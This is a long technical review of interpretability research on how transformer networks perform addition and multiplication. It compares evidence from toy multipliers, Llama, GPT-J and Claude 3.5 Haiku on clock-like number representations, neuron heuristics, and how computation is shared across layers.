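The digit products are most likely computed in layer 1's MLP, which acts on each stored pair before layer 2 fetches it. There are only 100 possible pairs of digits, so a modest number of neurons is enough. Bai and colleagues could read the running value from the residual stream after layer 2's attention and before its MLP. Attention with fixed weights only moves and adds vectors, so if the running value is accurately present at that point, the products must already have existed when layer 2 fetched them.

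Alternatively, the attention weights could vary with the digits, in which case the heads would do some of the multiplying, or layer 2's MLP could compute part of the answer directly from the digits. Bai and colleagues report no ablation or patching of either MLP, so they have not shown which part of the network does the multiplying. They also do not explain how the last MLP turns a running value such as 19 into the digit 9.

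### Evidence that the network tracks the running value

Bai and colleagues first tested which operand digits affect which answer digits. They replaced one operand digit at random and measured how much the score of each original answer digit changed, using 1,000 samples for each combination. In the successful network, the middle answer digits responded to the low digits of both operands, as they should. In the failed network, many of these effects were missing. The test is more informative about the failed network, because a network that is always right has to respond to every digit that can change the answer, whatever algorithm it uses.

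They then trained linear probes to predict the running value for the answer digits from c₂ to c₆. The probes had much smaller errors in the successful network than in the failed one. This comparison is a sensible control, because a probe can already make a good guess from copies of the digits. For random digits from 0 to 9, a linear formula can explain about 83% of the variance in s₃, the sum of four partial products, and still be off by about 16 on a typical problem. The size of the error matters because the network needs the running value to within half a unit to get the printed digit right. To test whether the network uses the running value, a researcher would have to swap it between two runs and check whether the printed digit and the later carries change to match.

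The third line of evidence concerns how the network represents digits. Each dimension of the embedding assigns one number to each of the ten digits. Bai and colleagues fitted these ten numbers with six functions: a constant, a sine and a cosine that repeat every ten digits, a sine and a cosine that repeat every five, and a function that alternates between even and odd digits. The median fit was R² = 0.84 for the embeddings, 0.95 for the output weights of the last MLP and 0.99 for the final activations. The six functions would explain about 56% of the variance in ten random numbers, so the fit for the embeddings is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper also reports perfect fits with a larger set of waves, but these are uninformative because that set has ten independent functions and can match any ten numbers.

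In the final activations, one direction separates even digits from odd ones, and each group forms a pentagon in two other directions. Together the pentagons make a prism in which each digit sits opposite the digit that differs from it by five. The failed network shows no such pattern. The fitted waves suit the last step of the recurrence because they have the same value at 19 as at 9, so converting the running value into waves gives the remainder without a separate step. The fits show that the network ends up with these waves, but not how it produces them.

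### Teaching the running value directly

If ordinary training fails because the network never finds the running value, supplying that value during training should help. Bai and colleagues attached a linear readout to each of two heads in layer 2. They trained the network to predict the next token as usual and, at the same time, to make these readouts match the running value at every answer position. The total loss was

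L = L(next token) + λ · L(running value)

where the second term is the mean squared error of the readouts and λ sets its weight. With this auxiliary loss, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without ever seeing a written step. It learned the outer digits first and worked inwards, with c₅ last.

This result is good evidence about why ordinary training failed. The architecture and the data were the same, so neither made the task impossible; gradient descent did not find the solution unaided. The result is weaker evidence about the algorithm in the network trained with disappearing steps. The two successful networks have similar attention patterns, and both collect pairs of digits in layer 1, but the network with the auxiliary loss also has a head in layer 2 that attends to all the digits it needs at once. So even networks this small can learn different circuits for the same task. The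 auxiliary loss is also specific to multiplication, since someone has to know the useful intermediate value in advance.

### Later results

Bai and colleagues began their study by noting that models such as GPT-4 failed at four-digit multiplication. Deng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 scored 4% when it answered directly and 77% when it wrote out its steps. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) note in *Close enough?* that commercial models have since become better at arithmetic and often use tools for larger calculations. Small open models without tools still make many mistakes. The five that Bolton and colleagues tested solved between 25% and 61% of a set of problems that went up to three digits by four.

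Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disputes the diagnosis, arguing that the long-range dependencies come from writing the numbers in a row and processing them with a transformer, not from multiplication itself. Wei arranged the partial products of two binary numbers in a grid and trained a network with 321 parameters to update each cell from its immediate neighbours. After training on numbers of two to six bits, the network multiplied every tested pair correctly, up to 4,096 bits. This shows that the dependencies come from the layout. But the grid already contains every product aᵢbⱼ, so the network only has to add and carry, and it takes more steps as the numbers get longer. A transformer with a fixed number of layers that reads digits in a row still has to gather the pairs of digits to multiply.

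Wei's network also learned from correct intermediate states, much as the successful networks of Bai and colleagues learned from written steps or running values. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer transformer without any of these aids, on a million four-digit problems with the highest digit first. With a space token between digits, three runs solved 89%, 80% and 78% of problems, while the single run without spaces solved 1%. They suggest that a space gives the network a position where it can prepare the next digit without also representing the previous one. They have not yet ruled out that the spaces help simply by adding positions for computation or making the columns easier to align.

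Their network seems to use these positions to hold carries. At the space before a digit, the incoming carry appears as an angle on a ring in the residual stream. Satariyan and colleagues copied the activations at this space from one problem to another. The paired problems had different carries but, in nearly all cases, the same sum of partial products. For one middle digit, copying after the fifth of the six layers changed the answer to fit the new carry in 84% of cases. For the next digit up, the carry was first usable at a neighbouring space and moved to the digit's own space only in later layers. The two-layer study lacks this kind of causal evidence, though these results come from a different network. Because the paired problems had the same sum, the copied activations could contain either the carry or the whole running value. Satariyan and colleagues also have not identified the attention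 heads that move this information.

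## How large language models spread arithmetic over their layers

The networks in the previous section learned almost nothing except multiplication and read numbers one digit at a time. A pretrained language model picks up arithmetic from general text, and many such models read short numbers whole. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999. To complete "226 − 68 =", it has to produce 158 in one step. Most research on arithmetic in pretrained models uses short problems like this, and most of it concerns addition.

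### How the operands reach the last token

The model predicts the answer from the residual stream at the last token, usually the equals sign, so information about both operands must reach that token. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested how late and how briefly this transfer can happen. They replaced each token's stream after the early layers with its average over many problems that had the same token and operators but different numbers elsewhere. For 36 + 59 =, the averaged stream at the equals sign would still indicate addition but contain no information about 36 or 59.

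On sums of three numbers, Llama 3 8B stayed accurate when the averaging covered the first 15 layers and failed when it covered 16. Mamidanna and colleagues then let only the last token read the operands, and only in layers 15 and 16 (counting from 0). The restricted model still solved 99.5% of the problems that the full model got right. It could not have added the first two numbers at an earlier position and passed on the subtotal, so it did all the adding at the last token. The experiment shows that transfer in two layers is sufficient, but the unrestricted model may also move operands in other layers. The two-layer multiplier of Bai and colleagues, by contrast, collected pairs of digits at earlier positions.

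Two other studies of Llama 3 8B point to the same layers. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that one head in layer 15 attends to the second operand and one in layer 16 to the first, while a head in layer 2 attends to the operator. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, also found that the second operand arrives at layer 15 and the first at layer 16.

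The transfer spans more layers in some other models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) attributes it mostly to attention heads in layers 9 to 14 of GPT-J, an older open model with 28 layers, with two more heads in layers 16 and 18. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) places it in layers 12 to 19 of the 44-layer GPT-NeoX-20B, partly because swapping attention outputs in those layers between two problems changed the answer's probability.

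### Adding 36 and 59 in separate parts

Once both operands have arrived, the MLPs have to combine them. The circuit that Ameisen and colleagues traced for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku does this along several paths. Some of its features describe an operand's last digit, others its exact value and others its rough size. Three paths lead from these features towards the answer:

- The last-digit path combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "the sum ends in 5".
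- The low-precision path combines rough sizes, such as "about 30" and "about 59".
- The medium-precision path uses more exact information about the operands to narrow the estimate to about 92.

The circuit combines the two numbers using what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features. One of these is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, like a single entry in an addition table. The circuit needs this step because of the parallelogram constraint.

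The paths then recombine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate can be off by as much as 4 without changing the answer. The circuit needs no separate carry, because the estimate of 92 already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9. Ameisen and colleagues report that almost none of the features represent the full answer until the very last layers.

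To test this circuit, they suppressed groups of features in Haiku by setting them to the negative of their normal values. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features weakened the whole last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. When they suppressed the "ends in 9" features, Haiku answered 91. Suppressing the features for the operands' rough sizes weakened the size estimate but did not affect the last-digit path.

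These results are good evidence that Haiku computes the last digit separately from the size of the sum, since both wrong answers are still in the nineties. They are weaker evidence of how it computes the last digit. Only one of the wrong answers fits the explanation that Haiku added a digit to itself. That would produce 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but the other answer would then have been 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into these digits. Setting features to negative values can also put the model in a state that no real prompt produces. Because attention patterns stayed fixed, the interventions did not test how Haiku fetches the operands.

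The circuit describes a single problem, but features connect in the same general order across all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100, from operands through lookup tables to sums.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues found a finer division in Llama 3 8B, where largely separate groups of MLP neurons handle the units, tens and hundreds. For each position, they selected the neurons whose activity best distinguished the digit problems there, such as 3 + 6 in the units of 123 + 456. They then replaced one group's activity with its activity on another problem. For example, replacing the units neurons' activity on 123 + 456 = 579 with their activity on 123 + 562 = 685 should change the answer to 575.

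Swaps in layers 15 to 24 produced the intended mixed answer in 51% of cases for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. Extending the swaps to layer 28 made little difference, so the later layers seem to matter less for computing digits. The success rates were lower in the larger Llama 3 70B, at 24%, 15% and 33.5%.

These groups are large, covering about 60% of a layer's neurons on average. The main experiments left out sums with carries, so the digits were independent of one another. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues report that sums with carries use the same mechanisms.

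### Neurons as partial rules

Nikankin and colleagues studied all four arithmetic operations in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used activation patching to find the attention heads and MLPs that affect the answer. The first MLP mattered at the operands and the operator, where it adds numerical detail to each token, and the middle and late MLPs mattered at the last token. In Llama 3 8B, a linear probe could read the answer only at the last token, from layer 16 onwards. The answer first became readable at layer 39 of 80 in Llama 3 70B, layer 14 of 32 in Pythia and layer 17 of 28 in GPT-J.

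Arithmetic requires only a few of the neurons in these layers. Llama 3 8B could still compute the answers when Nikankin and colleagues kept only the 200 most important neurons in each of the last 16 layers, about 1.5% of the total, and replaced the activity of the others with its average. Each operation has its own set of 3,200 neurons. For any two operations, an average of 54% of the neurons in their combined sets belong to both.

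Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the answers in that range. Others respond to results with a certain remainder or to operands with certain digits. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of partial rules a "bag of heuristics". In an invented example, for 7 × 8, one neuron raises the scores of answers from 50 to 60, another raises those of even answers, and a third raises those of multiples of 7. 56 is the only answer whose score all three raise. The neurons can be in different layers because the residual stream adds up their outputs. Some neurons respond to one operand and seem to prepare information for later layers.

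An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule. It counted a match when the rule predicted at least 60% of the problems that activated the neuron most. This is a fairly loose test, because the list of possible rules was long and one neuron could match several. Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the types of rule themselves.

The ablations are stronger evidence. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it applies to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and had less effect on other problems. A second experiment switched off only the neurons that best matched the rules that should apply to a particular problem. This hurt accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons belonging to other rules. In Pythia, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at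 every stage of training examined, so there was no sign that the model had relied on a different method earlier in training.

The account explains mistakes less well. Problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right. The neurons' combined support for the correct answer was only slightly lower on the problems it got wrong.

Later work suggests that these neurons are not specific to equations. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) looked for them in three Llama models, using the same calculations written as equations, word problems and Python code. The three formats shared a small group of neurons for all four operations. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, copying the shared neurons' activity into the failed run usually corrected the answer, and did so in more than 97%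 of addition and subtraction cases. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from how the shared neurons are activated, not from separate circuits. But the copied activity comes from layers where the answer can already be read, so the copying may have just transferred the answer.

### Numbers as positions on clocks

Other research starts with how models represent numbers. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) studied a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on addition and found that it depends on Fourier features, waves that repeat at regular intervals as the number increases. Kantamneni and Tegmark extended this idea to GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning them. They describe the representation of a number *a* with nine functions: *a* itself, plus a sine and a cosine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each pair gives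 a position on a circle, like a hand on a clock. On the clock with period 10, the hand points to 6 for the number 36 and to 9 for the number 59.

On this account, the model adds two numbers by adding their angles. Moving the hand from 6 by nine more steps brings it to 5, the last digit of 95. On the clock with period 100, the same operation gives 95. For two angles α and β, the cosine of the sum is

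cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

so adding on a clock requires multiplying quantities that depend on the two operands. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models use such identities, but they could not isolate this step. They can say which layers seem to combine the operands, but not how those layers do it.

To test the representation, the researchers replaced GPT-J's activations at the first operand with the values given by the nine functions. In a run on a different sum, inserting the original activations raised the score of the original answer by 8.34, and inserting the fitted values raised it by 7.21. Inserting the best fit with nine powers of a, from a to a⁹, raised it by only 3.09. GPT-J therefore seems to use most of the information in the waves when it adds.

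In GPT-J, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 appear to build a clock representation of the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 use it to produce the answer. Neuron activity depends mainly on the separate operands in the first group and on their sum in the second. The boundary is approximate, since the outputs of layers 14 to 18 gradually come to resemble the sum's representation, and four attention heads in layers 15 to 18 carry information about both the operands and the sum.

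Newer models may rely less on these waves. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) examined layer 43 of 48 in Gemma 4 12B, a Google model that writes numbers digit by digit. They found 22 directions in the residual stream along which swapping the values between two problems usually swapped the answers too. The 11 directions closest to Fourier waves recovered only 23% of this effect, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma may still use such waves in earlier layers, since layer 43 is close to the output.

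The same study found that Gemma computes more of the answer than the digit it is about to write. Thirteen combinations of the 22 directions have no direct effect on the choice of the current digit. When two answers began with the same digit, swapping the values along these 13 left the first digit unchanged but switched the second in 77.6% of cases.

### What is different about multiplication

There is less evidence on multiplication, but it suggests that models use information from more layers to compute products. In Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues needed only six attention heads to reproduce most of the model's behaviour on addition, subtraction or division. Multiplication took 20 heads, and the match was less close (0.90, compared with 0.96 to 0.98). Fourteen of the 20 heads are outside layers 15 and 16, some as early as layer 2 and one as late as layer 22.

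Mamidanna and colleagues found a similar difference when they let the last token read the operands only in layers 15 and 16. The table shows how many of the problems that each full model solved were still solved under this restriction.

| Operation on two numbers | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 85% | 77% |
| Subtraction | 99% | 89% |
| Multiplication | 71% | 50% |
| Division | 89% | 78% |

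The researchers had chosen these two layers for sums of three numbers, so some drop in performance on other problems is unsurprising. But the drop was largest for multiplication in both models. Neither study shows what the additional heads or layers contribute.

One possible reason is that multiplication needs greater precision. Haiku's method of combining a last digit with an estimate could also work for products, because the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the operands. But the estimate has to be within 5 of the answer, which allows an error of about 5% for a sum near 95 and only about 0.6% for a product near 900. A model might need more partial rules or more information about each operand to reach that precision. None of these studies tests this explanation.

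The other accounts of addition don't carry over easily to multiplication. Independent circuits for each digit position would not be enough, because the tens digit of a product depends on both the units and tens digits of the operands, even when there are no carries. Kantamneni and Tegmark's closest test used problems of the form a × 1.5, where the nine functions recovered about two thirds of the effect of the original activations, compared with 86% for addition. The functions also did worse than a general-purpose compression of the activations. Because the multiplier was always 1.5, this test concerns how the model represents one number rather than how it multiplies two.

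*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) mapped connections between components in five models, using expressions that mix addition, subtraction and multiplication. The circuits were similar whether the problems used numerals or number words, but differed when the models had to spell out the same expressions without calculating. Because the expressions mix operations, these results do not isolate a circuit for multiplication.

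### One algorithm or many partial rules

The following table compares where these studies place each stage. Layer numbers start from 0, except for GPT-NeoX, where they start from 1.

| Study | Model | Moving the operands | Combining them | Writing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamidanna and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 15–16 | 15–31, with writing | 15–31, with combining |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Mainly 15–16, more widely for multiplication | 16–31, with writing | 16–31, with combining |
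| Baeumel and colleagues (2025) | Llama 3 8B | Arrival at 15 and 16 | 15–24 | Not separated |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | Mostly 9–14 | 14–18 | 19–27 |
| Baeumel and colleagues (2026) | GPT-NeoX-20B | 12–19 | From about 20 | About 35–44 for larger sums |

The sharpest boundary is the arrival of the operands in Llama 3 8B, where blocking one more layer makes the model fail. The boundary between combining the operands and writing the answer is much less clear and depends on the method. In GPT-J, a probe could already detect the answer at layer 17, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe layers up to 18 as still building the sum. For GPT-NeoX, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann applied the model's final output map to earlier layers. This method detects an answer only once it is in the form the final map uses, so a trained probe might find it earlier. With their method, the answer ranked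 first from about layer 32 for easier sums, but only at the last layer for harder ones.

The studies broadly agree that attention moves the operands and MLPs then combine them, but they disagree about how the MLPs do this. On the clock account, the MLPs build one shared representation of the sum, which later layers read. On the bag-of-heuristics account, many neurons add support for different sets of answers, and the correct answer ends up with the most support.

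The two accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could be part of the clock method, with a period of 10, but it also fits the rule "the result ends in 5", so labelling neurons cannot show which account is correct. Ameisen and colleagues consider many of their features to be high-precision and low-precision versions of the clock method, but features for numbers that begin with particular digits do not fit that method's periodic waves.

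Ablations do not settle the question either. Removing one rule usually leaves the model with some ability to answer, which we would expect if many neurons contribute separately, but a model with several clocks could also still answer after one was damaged. A better test would change the sum on one clock in the middle layers, then check whether all the later neurons thought to read that clock respond as if the sum had changed.

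For addition, a mixture of these accounts fits the evidence best. Haiku's circuit has several parallel paths, but the steps within each path depend on earlier ones, so the answer is not just a sum of independent contributions from neurons. The case for a single clock algorithm is weaker, because nobody has isolated the step that adds the angles, and the waves explain little of the late-layer effect in Gemma. For multiplication, the bag of heuristics is the only one of these accounts that researchers have tested on products of two varying numbers. The ablations support it, but they do not show how the rules for a product depend on one another across layers.

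## The different ways a computation can be shared among layers

The bag-of-heuristics and clock accounts both describe arithmetic as spread across many layers, but only the clock account requires the middle layers to pass a finished sum to the later layers.

### Three forms in a toy multiplier

The toy multiplier computes the product of two digits, a and b, as ¼[(a + b)² − (a − b)²] and writes it to coordinate P of the residual stream. Small changes to this network show three ways two layers can share the computation of 2 × 9.

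In a multi-step circuit, a later layer reads an intermediate result and transforms it. For example, an earlier layer might write 18 to coordinate P, and a later layer might read P and write the last digit, 8, to a new coordinate.

digits → earlier layer → product → later layer → last digit

In cross-layer superposition, the layers contribute to one feature in parallel. Suppose the neurons that square the sum are in the earlier layer and the neurons that square the difference are in the later layer. The earlier layer adds 121/4 = 30.25 to P. The later layer also computes its contribution from the digits and adds −49/4 = −12.25, which brings P to 18.

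digits → earlier layer → one part of the product
digits → later layer → the other part of the product

Neither layer multiplies, but for 7 × 8 the earlier layer contributes 56.25, which is so close to 56 that a researcher who looked only at that problem might conclude that this layer does the whole multiplication.

In gradual build-up, one layer makes the feature, and later layers amplify it or re-express it in another direction. For example, the earlier layer might write 18 to P, and the later one might read P and add another 18. The final map would then have to halve the total. The later layer could also copy the 18 to a new coordinate, Q. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that MLPs often relay features in this way, because they measured feature directions drifting between layers.

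digits → earlier layer → product → later layer → the same product, stronger or in another direction

One network can combine these forms. In Yarotsky's construction for squaring a number, the successive sawtooth functions form a multi-step circuit, and the corrections computed from them add up in parallel.

### Scattering the neurons of one layer

The split into two squares is a very simple case of parallel work because each layer's part has an obvious meaning. A construction by the researcher Lucius Bushnaq shows that the parts don't need an obvious meaning. It starts from the one-layer MLP that Hänni and colleagues built to approximate the AND of every pair of features.

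In that MLP, each neuron takes a random subset of the features as input and outputs the number present minus 1, or 0 if that is negative. It therefore fires whenever at least two features in its subset are present. Averaging the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain two particular features shows whether both are present. If they are, each of those neurons outputs at least 1. Otherwise, only a few fire, because few features are present at once and the subsets overlap little. When each feature has its own input coordinate, the number of neurons needed for a given accuracy grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features.

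The same principle works for a small multiplication table, with subsets chosen by hand. Let both digits range from 6 to 9. There are eight input features (four possible first digits and four possible second digits) and 16 problems, each of which is an AND of two features. One neuron per problem would take 16 neurons, but 12 are enough. The four digits split into two pairs in three ways:

- 6 and 7, 8 and 9
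- 6 and 8, 7 and 9
- 6 and 9, 7 and 8

Each split has four neurons, one for each way to choose a pair for the first digit and a pair for the second. For example, one neuron fires when the first digit is 6 or 7 and the second is 8 or 9. Three neurons fire on each problem, one from each split. The stream has 16 output coordinates, one per problem, and each neuron that fires adds 1/3 to the coordinates of the four problems it responds to. For 7 × 8, the coordinate for 7 × 8 reaches 1, nine others reach 1/3 and the rest stay at 0. The final map scores each answer by adding the coordinates of the problems that have that answer, so the score for 56 is the sum of the coordinates for 7 × 8 and 8 × 7. The correct answer gets the highest score in all 16 problems.

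Bushnaq's step is to give each neuron of such a network to a randomly chosen layer of a deeper one. For a tidier picture, let layer 1 have the four neurons of the first split, layer 2 those of the second and layer 3 those of the third. The function stays the same for these reasons:

1. The input features occupy coordinates that no MLP writes to, so every layer receives exactly the same digits.
2. Each neuron keeps its input weights, so it produces the same output as it did in the single layer.
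3. Each neuron adds that output to the output coordinates, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

But the stream between the layers is different. The table shows the score each answer to 7 × 8 would get if the final map were applied early.

| Answer | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| 54 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 48 and 63 (each) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
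| 42 and 72 (each) | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 49 and 64 (each) | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

After layer 1, four answers tie. The coordinate for 7 × 8 holds 1/3, which means only that the first digit is 6 or 7 and the second is 8 or 9. This partial value depends on which neurons were randomly assigned to layer 1, and another assignment would produce different ones. After layer 2, 56 still ties with 54, because the neurons that have fired so far also support 6 × 9 and 9 × 6. No single MLP contains the AND for 7 × 8. To predict its final value before the last layer has run, a researcher would have to combine neurons from all three MLPs.

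The construction depends on keeping inputs and outputs in separate subspaces. If the subspaces overlapped, layer 1's output would mix with the inputs to layers 2 and 3. Layer normalisation also causes difficulty because it rescales the digits by an amount that depends on everything else in the stream. Fixed weights can compensate for this only when the rescaling is predictable.

### Why training might spread out a single step

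Lindsey and colleagues point out that layers naturally share a computation when the model has more layers than the computation has steps. A 32-layer model can place a one-step computation in any of its 32 layers and a two-step computation in any of 496 pairs of layers, with the first step in the earlier layer. It can also split each step across several layers.

Gradient descent is likely to split a computation among layers. Suppose nothing reads P until the final map. Adding a small amount to P then changes the loss equally, whichever layer adds it. When the product is too low, gradient descent makes every layer with access to the digits add a little more to P, and it stops once the total is right. The loss is no lower if one layer does all the work. A single layer may also lack free neurons, since its neurons are used in many other computations.

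Training may not need to build each part from scratch. Hänni and colleagues proved that a linear readout can approximately recover pairwise ANDs from a wide enough MLP with random weights. Several untrained layers would then each contain a rough version that training could combine, although the proof covers only one layer. Shi and colleagues found no published bound on how many features a network can distribute across its layers, so the limits of such sharing are unclear.

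### Cutting the hand-over

Let y be the stream before the earlier layer, and let f and g be the functions that the earlier and later layers compute. After both layers, the stream is

y + f(y) + g(y + f(y))

The hand-over is the f(y) inside g. To cut it, we give the later layer y alone but leave the earlier layer's output in the stream:

y + f(y) + g(y)

If the result stays the same, the later layer did not depend on the earlier layer's output. Removing the earlier layer completely instead deletes both copies of f(y). The table compares the two interventions for 2 × 9.

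| Form | Normal result | Hand-over cut | Earlier layer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step circuit | Last digit = 8 | Last digit = 0 | Last digit = 0 |
| Cross-layer superposition | P = 18 | P = 18 | P = −12.25 |
| Gradual build-up (amplified) | P = 36 | P = 18 | P = 0 |

Ordinary ablation spoils the result in all three networks, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Cutting the connection from the earlier layer to the later one destroys the result of the multi-step circuit but doesn't affect the result of cross-layer superposition. The same cut weakens an amplified feature, which still varies correctly with the problem. If the later layer had copied the product to Q, the cut would leave Q empty, but P would still hold 18.

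The test needs more care in a trained network. The earlier layer may also affect the later one through layers in between, so those routes have to be cut as well. The earlier layer usually passes on many features at once, and a large effect may come from something other than the product. It is therefore better to swap in only the relevant value from another problem than to subtract the layer's whole output. Backup mechanisms can also restore the result after the hand-over is removed, even if the result normally depends on it.

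Comparing directions cannot replace the cut, though it looks easier. An earlier layer that writes in a direction unrelated to the final result may well have made an intermediate value for a later step, but it may also have only re-expressed a feature, which changes the feature's direction too.

Gradual growth is weak evidence of cross-layer superposition for a similar reason. Suppose that P rises from 6 to 12 to 18 over three layers. Each layer may have computed a third of the product from the digits, or the first layer may have computed the product at a third of its strength and the other two may have read P and increased it. A probe would give identical readings in both cases, but if the later layers were prevented from reading P, it would still reach 18 in the first case and would stay at 6 in the second. Lindsey and colleagues observed many features that form gradually over several layers,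 but they do not count this as proof of cross-layer superposition because amplification would look the same. The presence of a feature at many layers is even weaker evidence because, as Shi and colleagues note, the feature may have persisted from an earlier layer.

### Skipping and swapping layers

Swapping two neighbouring layers is a crude version of the hand-over test. The layer that used to run second now runs first and cannot receive the other's output, but both still add to the stream. Deleting a layer also removes its contribution, so a network that tolerates deletion must be redundant, and cross-layer superposition does not require redundancy. In the scattered multiplication table, swapping layers changes nothing, but deleting layer 3 leaves 56 and 54 tied.

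Researchers first ran such experiments on image classifiers. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) compared a 15-layer network without a residual stream to a 110-layer network with one, built from 54 modules. Deleting any layer reduced the 15-layer network to guessing, while deleting any one module from the residual network made no noticeable difference, except for a modest effect from the few modules that reduce the image's resolution. With ten modules deleted, the residual network's error was only about 20%, compared with 90% for guessing. Its error also rose smoothly as the researchers swapped more pairs of modules.

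They explained this by expanding the network's formula into separate paths. Each path goes either through or around each module, so n modules give 2ⁿ paths, and deleting one module leaves half of them. Most of the gradient during training came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) then reported an error of 6.42% for a 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block, compared with 6.61% and 6.37% for two 110-layer networks of the same size. A shallow, parallel network can therefore get most of the benefit of 110 layers, though this does not prove that the deep networks work in parallel internally.

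Language models are similarly tolerant. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the deletion experiment in a transformer and found that only the first layer was crucial. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted individual layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, then tested them on a million tokens of general text. The models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy, but interfering with the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia.

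Swapping neighbouring layers in the middle of the network did less harm than deleting layers there. We would expect this if neighbouring layers make separate contributions that the model needs, so it is better evidence that layers work in parallel than the fact that the model tolerates deletions. But the result is an average over ordinary text, much of which is easy to predict, and a circuit whose steps are several layers apart would also still work if neighbouring layers were swapped.

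### How language models use their depth

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) concentrated on mathematics because one would expect order to matter most there, and because earlier studies had found mathematical tasks unusually sensitive to skipped or reordered layers. In their main experiment, they gave the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B ten school-level word problems, skipped one layer at a time, and measured how much the output of every later layer changed.

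Skipping a layer in the first half of the network considerably changed what later layers computed, while skipping one in the second half changed it little, even though the model's prediction was affected about as much. The layers in the second half therefore seem to do important work largely independently of one another. Skipping one of them only at earlier tokens barely affected the tokens that followed, unless it was one of a few layers at the very top.

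They also tested direct hand-overs between layers by subtracting one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer, without letting the change spread further. Only some pairs of layers showed a strong dependence, and the two layers were not always close together. So the model does contain multi-step links among its many independent contributions. But the test covers whole layers, so it does not identify which feature one layer passes to another.

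These results fit the bag-of-heuristics account of short sums. In Llama 3 8B, the operands arrive about halfway through the layers, so the MLPs that do the arithmetic are in the second half. If these layers behave like the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, most of those MLPs contribute to the answer in parallel. Nobody has yet blocked the transfer between layers that the clock account requires.

Csordás and colleagues then tested whether models use more layers on harder problems. They computed a score that rises when later layers have more influence, using 20 examples for each level of difficulty or number of reasoning steps. The score did not increase with either. They also trained linear maps to predict the activations of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of the 1.5-billion version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads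 similar work over more layers. Transformers that they trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps, so the architecture does not prevent models from doing so.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended the comparison to Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. It defined effective depth as the layer after which a model mostly strengthens what is already in the residual stream. This was layer 16 to 20 of 28 in the smallest models and layer 42 to 46 of 64 in the largest. Effective depth did not rise consistently with harder problems, or in models trained to write long chains of thought. The figures depend heavily on the definition. A measure based on when the most likely next tokens settle put the transition in the largest models at layers 58 to 61. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such measures are unstable.

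*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) found more mixed results on a relational reasoning task. Pretrained models showed some evidence of adapting their use of depth to the task's difficulty, and models trained under fewer constraints showed the strongest evidence. Those models settled on plausible answers in earlier layers when the task was easier and used more layers to integrate information when it was harder.

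Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, tried to infer how layers share work from the way errors shrink with depth. If each of ℓ layers estimates the same overall change to the stream with an independent error, and adds 1/ℓ of its estimate, the errors partly cancel and their total shrinks as 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum the loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss due to limited depth should shrink as 1/ℓ. If the layers instead took small steps along a smooth path, that part should eventually shrink as 1/ℓ³.

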